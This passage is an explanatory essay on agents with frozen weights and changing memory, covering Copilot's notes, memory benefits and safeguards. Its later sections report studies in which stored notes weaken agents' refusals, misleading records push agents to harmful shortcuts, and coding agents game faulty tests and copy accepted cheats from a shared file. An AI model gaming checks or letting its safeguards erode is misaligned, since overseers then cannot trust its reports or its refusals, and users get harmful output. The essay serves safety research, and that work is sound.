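Continued learning might also make models safer. The same essay suggests that developers could correct a model soon after it misbehaved in a situation they had not foreseen. Retraining might fix the problem more thoroughly than a new instruction in the system prompt. A company could also give a model a little training in good character every day before redeploying it.

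It is unclear whether methods that teach a model new skills would teach it good behaviour equally well. Zou and Donz found that accurate feedback about past jobs made later predictions worse. A correction to a model's behaviour could go wrong in a similar way, so the developer would need to test for side effects before relying on it. For urgent faults, changing the system prompt may remain the better first response, as it was with GPT-4o.

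A model that remembers what it has done might also explain its decisions better. At present, developers may ask a model to explain a decision when the reasoning behind it is no longer in the model's context. A longer memory would help only if the model reported it honestly. Adding one would not require changing the weights. If the model stored its memories as readable text, people could inspect them for signs of trouble, which they cannot easily do with weights.

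## Agents with fixed weights and a changing memory

Many developers already use text to store what a language model learns. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor. Its developer can freeze the weights but let the agent keep notes, rewrite its instructions, save tools it has built and collect examples of past work. When the agent starts a new task, some of this material goes into its context window and influences what it does.

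In symbols, the agent's next action is

*a* = *F*(*x*, *M*)

where *F* is the frozen model, *x* is the current task and *M* is everything the agent has stored. Freezing the weights fixes *F*, but a change in *M* can still change the action. The frozen antibiotic models in Oxford also responded to new inputs, but those inputs described patients. An agent writes part of its own input.

### One lesson, from writing to use

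GitHub (2026) gives an example in *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*. Its coding assistant, Copilot, is reviewing a developer's proposed change and finds the version number v2.1.4 in three files, one each for the client software, the server and the documentation. Copilot stores a note that the three numbers must match, along with the reason and the line where each number appears.

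When an agent next works on the same project, the software adds the most recent notes to its instructions. The agent checks the three lines before relying on the note. If the note still holds, an agent that changes one number will also change the other two. If a less experienced developer changes only one, Copilot can point out the omission. If the code now contradicts the note, the instructions encourage the agent to store a corrected version.

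The weights are the same as before, but Copilot behaves differently on this project for as long as the note lasts.

### Limits, legibility and sharing

The 2026 essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* draws three distinctions between kinds of update:

- Bounded updates keep a system within some distance of the version that evaluators tested. Unbounded updates can take it any distance away.
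- People can read legible updates, such as notes in plain English. Inscrutable updates, such as most changes to weights, are much harder to interpret.
- Individual updates affect one copy of a system. Shared updates affect many copies.

All three are matters of degree. According to the essay, the risks of continual learning are much more severe when updates are unbounded and inscrutable, and even more severe when many copies share a memory that nobody can read.

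Copilot's note about version numbers is legible, and everyone working on the project shares it. It is less clear whether such notes are bounded. A developer can limit their length, but a single line may still change an agent's behaviour greatly, just as a small adapter can change a model's answers.

Updates that people can read are easier to correct. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* that in November 2026 Google began letting Gemini users see, edit and delete what the chatbot remembers about them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a user can delete a harmful document, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

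Deleting a note may not remove everything that came from it. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes a memory system that merges similar notes and derives new ones from groups of old ones, so a bad lesson could survive in a later note after someone deletes the original.

Inspection also becomes harder as memory grows. A person can read one agent's 5,000 words of notes in half an hour, but 1,000 such agents would have five million words. Notes that are harmless separately can be harmful together, and 1,000 notes form almost 500,000 pairs. Even accurate notes can mislead an agent. If many of them record that a customer received a refund and gave a high rating, the agent could start offering refunds to everyone. Evaluators cannot easily recreate such a memory before release, because it may reflect months of connected events.

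Bad notes could also spread to other agents more easily than a bad weight change, because an agent's text files are much easier to copy than its weights.

### How much usefulness notes recover

Three studies compared agents with and without stored notes. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6-Astra control a simulated two-armed robot. After each of up to 15 practice runs at a task, the model rewrote its notes, which were limited to 32 kilobytes, or roughly 5,000 words. The researchers then froze the notes and tested the robot on 510 other scenes. The version without these notes still had a short description of each task, based on one demonstration.

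Tablan and colleagues, who work for the company that makes their memory system, tested agents on 97 requests from simulated bank customers, presenting each request four times. All the agents could search the bank's policy documents, but only some kept notes. After a failure, the agents that kept notes received the correct sequence of actions.

GitHub ran a trial with real developers, measuring how often they merged the changes its coding agent proposed.

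| Model or agent | Measure | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | Robot tasks completed | 46.7% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Bank requests handled correctly | 24.8% | 39.7% |
| Mistral Large | Bank requests handled correctly | 6.4% | 17.0% |
| GitHub's coding agent | Proposed changes merged | 83% | 90% |

The robot study is the best evidence that notes can help in new situations. On tasks that included both familiar and unfamiliar arrangements of objects, the robot succeeded in 87.5% of the unfamiliar scenes and 83.1% of the familiar ones. The notes helped most on tasks that needed high precision, raising the success rate from 11.3% to 82.5%.

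The bank figures understate the eventual benefit of the notes, because they include the first attempt at each request, when the memory held no notes on it. Claude Sonnet 5 handled 26 of the 97 requests correctly on the first attempt and 48 on the fourth. But the study repeated the same requests, so it provides little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

Much of the gain at the bank depended on someone supplying the right answer. When Mistral Large learned only whether it had succeeded, it averaged 10.3%. The robot depended less on outside help. In the final scenes of four tasks, it succeeded 35% of the time without notes, 80% when it judged its own practice runs, and 95% when it also learned the official result of each run. *ReasoningBank* (2025) also reports consistent gains from strategy notes that agents draw from both successes and failures.

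Notes can also make an agent much worse. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) tested models on 134 simulated household tasks. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters completed 72.4% of them without stored examples, but only 20.1% when given full records of earlier runs. Adapting the records to the current task raised the figure to 81.3%, although the improvement over no memory was not statistically significant. With the full records, a larger model dropped less, from 87.3% to 69.4%.

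Outdated notes cause a similar problem. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, describes a test in which the facts changed after an agent had learned them. An agent with no memory scored 0.31. An agent that only added to its notes scored 0.21, and so did one that replaced older entries with the newest.

### Refusals that weaken as notes build up

The same mechanism can weaken an agent's safeguards. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work on ordinary software repairs for three rounds and summarise the strategies it had used. They then asked it to write harmful programs, first without the summaries and then with them. In another experiment, an agent improved its workflow, the steps it follows to produce an answer. The last column of the table shows the results when the researchers added a short caution to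 the agent's instructions.

| What the agent changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | After, with a caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Notes | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

With the notes, the agent neither refused nor succeeded in about a quarter of cases, so counting refusals alone would exaggerate the harm. The rise in successful attacks is still large for an agent that had only been repairing software.

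The new workflow generated three answers independently and then selected one. Although this looked harmless, the selection step could favour a more detailed answer that was also more harmful. In one case, it selected a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a simulation.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave a model records in which some shortcut had earned good ratings. In one, a medical agent whose past patients had liked reassurance told someone who had been shot to take deep breaths. The models chose harmful shortcuts in 71.8% of cases on average, but never did so without the records. Telling them to treat the records as references and decide for themselves reduced the figure to 51.4%. The researchers wrote the records to encourage harmful shortcuts, so these figures measure how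 easily such records can mislead a model, not how often ordinary use would produce them.

The change can be sudden. In a simulation of 100 customer service conversations, the researchers tested the agent after every ten. Its behaviour stayed stable until the 60th conversation and then became much less safe. Shortly before the change, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The test after the 50th conversation showed no sign of the change. This was one simulation with ten test questions, so the timing means little.

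Saved tools can be unsafe too. Agents that built a tool for one task and reused it for a more sensitive one acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average across eight models. The experiment had no comparison without saved tools, so it does not show how much of the unsafe behavior came from reusing them.

### A cheat that spread through a shared record

Agents that share a memory can also learn from one another's misconduct. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with coding agents. (This is not the Vaid who simulated intensive care records.) Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents were instructed not to write code just to pass particular tests and to report any task they could not complete.

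All the agents used the same model, gpt-5.6-luna, with the same weights. When they worked alone, 7% broke the rule. In teams, every agent could open a file containing the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, with code that passed the tests marked as accepted. When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of agents in teams cheated even though the file was empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated when given that sentence, while only four of 68 agents in teams with an empty file cheated without it.

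Agents may copy an accepted cheat because they treat its acceptance as permission, or because it shows them how to pass the faulty test. The evidence supports both explanations. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so approval mattered, but most agents still used the method.

The frozen weights still mattered, because some models were much easier to influence than others. Adding one accepted cheat to the file raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the file contained an accepted cheat.

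Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could read the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with one faulty test. It is still unknown whether a cheat in a long-term memory would have lasting effects.

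### What restrictions on memory cost

The simplest restriction is to let notes expire. GitHub deletes a Copilot note after 28 days without use, and the count may restart whenever Copilot checks the note and uses it. Expiry removes lessons that are rarely needed. If a team prepares its accounts software for the new tax year every April, last year's note will be gone and the team will have to teach Copilot the lesson again.

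GitHub has not published any measurements of the effect of expiry. The test Bronsdon describes supports removing outdated notes, but a 28-day limit removes unused notes, which are not always the wrong ones. An agent that wrongly offered refunds every day could keep doing so indefinitely, because daily use would stop the note behind the habit from expiring.

Checking notes before use deals with errors more directly. GitHub planted notes that contradicted the code, and reports that its agents found and corrected them in every test case. This works because the agent can compare the note with the code. A belief that refunds please customers can't be checked this way, and Copilot has to rely on its own judgement about users' personal preferences.

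Another option is to require approval before the agent saves a note. GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026) describes a permission request that tells the user who will be able to see the new note. Each request interrupts the user, and people who receive many will probably stop reading them. GitHub gives no evidence of how many bad notes the requests prevent.

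Automatic approval has better evidence behind it. For example, Gao and colleagues' strict statistical test let through few useless changes to agents' instructions and memory without reducing the average gain. Tablan and colleagues use a simpler safeguard, saving nothing until a conversation has ended and the result is known. This keeps confident mistakes out of the memory while the agent is still working.

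Approval gives less protection if agents can still read what the reviewer rejected. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats but left them in the shared file. Of the 172 agents that then read the file, 59 cheated. Removing rejected work completely might help more, but Vaid did not test this.

Giving each user a separate memory limits how far a bad lesson can spread. The low rate of cheating among agents without a cheating neighbour is indirect evidence for this. Separation also protects privacy, but it limits the spread of useful lessons too. Mistral Large handled 28.9% of bank requests correctly when it used notes written by Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 17.0% when it built up its own. The difference was partly because Claude's notes were complete from the start. By the fourth attempt, Mistral reached 23.7% with its own notes, so keeping the two memories apart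 probably lowered its success rate by closer to five percentage points than twelve. In the robot study, GPT-6-Astra's notes raised the success rate of a weaker model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 23.8% to 53.8% on one group of scenes.

Isolated agents also miss warnings. In Vaid's networks, cheating on the first problem reached 30% when honest agents stayed silent but only 12% when they warned others about the faulty test. Warnings reduced cheating much less after the system had accepted a cheat.

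GitHub Copilot has both separate and shared memories. A user's preferences apply only to that user, while a project's notes are shared among everyone with access to both the project and Copilot's memory. Only people with permission to change the code can cause Copilot to create these shared notes. GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Business, Enterprise* (2026) explains that company administrators can export users' preferences for auditing or delete them in bulk. Exporting gives companies access to the preferences, but someone still has to read them.

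Resets can remove a bad influence even if nobody knows which note caused it. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty file. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated on it, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When new agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated. Most of the influence therefore came from the conversation, and starting a new one removed it while keeping the notes.

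Erasing the notes as well reduces performance much more. GPT-6-Astra's success rate on robot tasks would fall from 81.7% to 46.7% until the model had practised again. A developer who saves dated copies of the notes and knows roughly when the trouble began can restore an earlier copy and lose only the lessons since then. In Shao and colleagues' service simulation, the copy from the 50th conversation would have been a good choice.

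### Whether frozen weights make a frozen system

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative does not count memory as continual learning, because the weights stay the same. This distinction is useful for repairs, since deleting a note is far easier than correcting a weight, but much less useful for deciding how long a safety test remains valid. A test of Shao and colleagues' coding agent without its notes would have found that it refused almost every harmful request, which would have been accurate for the model but badly wrong for the agent with its notes.

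An agent with frozen weights and a changing memory is an adaptive system built around a locked model. Its developer can justifiably call the model frozen, but users and regulators deal with the whole agent, and calling the agent frozen would suggest that it is more predictable than it is.

Yao and colleagues' robot was closer to a frozen system, because the researchers fixed its notes before testing it. A company could do the same by letting agents collect lessons, choosing which to keep, testing the model and notes together, and releasing both as a new version. Users would have to wait for corrections, as they do with retrained models. The company would also have to fix the agent's instructions, saved tools and workflow, and control what it reads while it works. Vaid's agents had fixed weights and no long-term memory of their own, but a file of their teammates' code was enough to make nearly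 all of them cheat.
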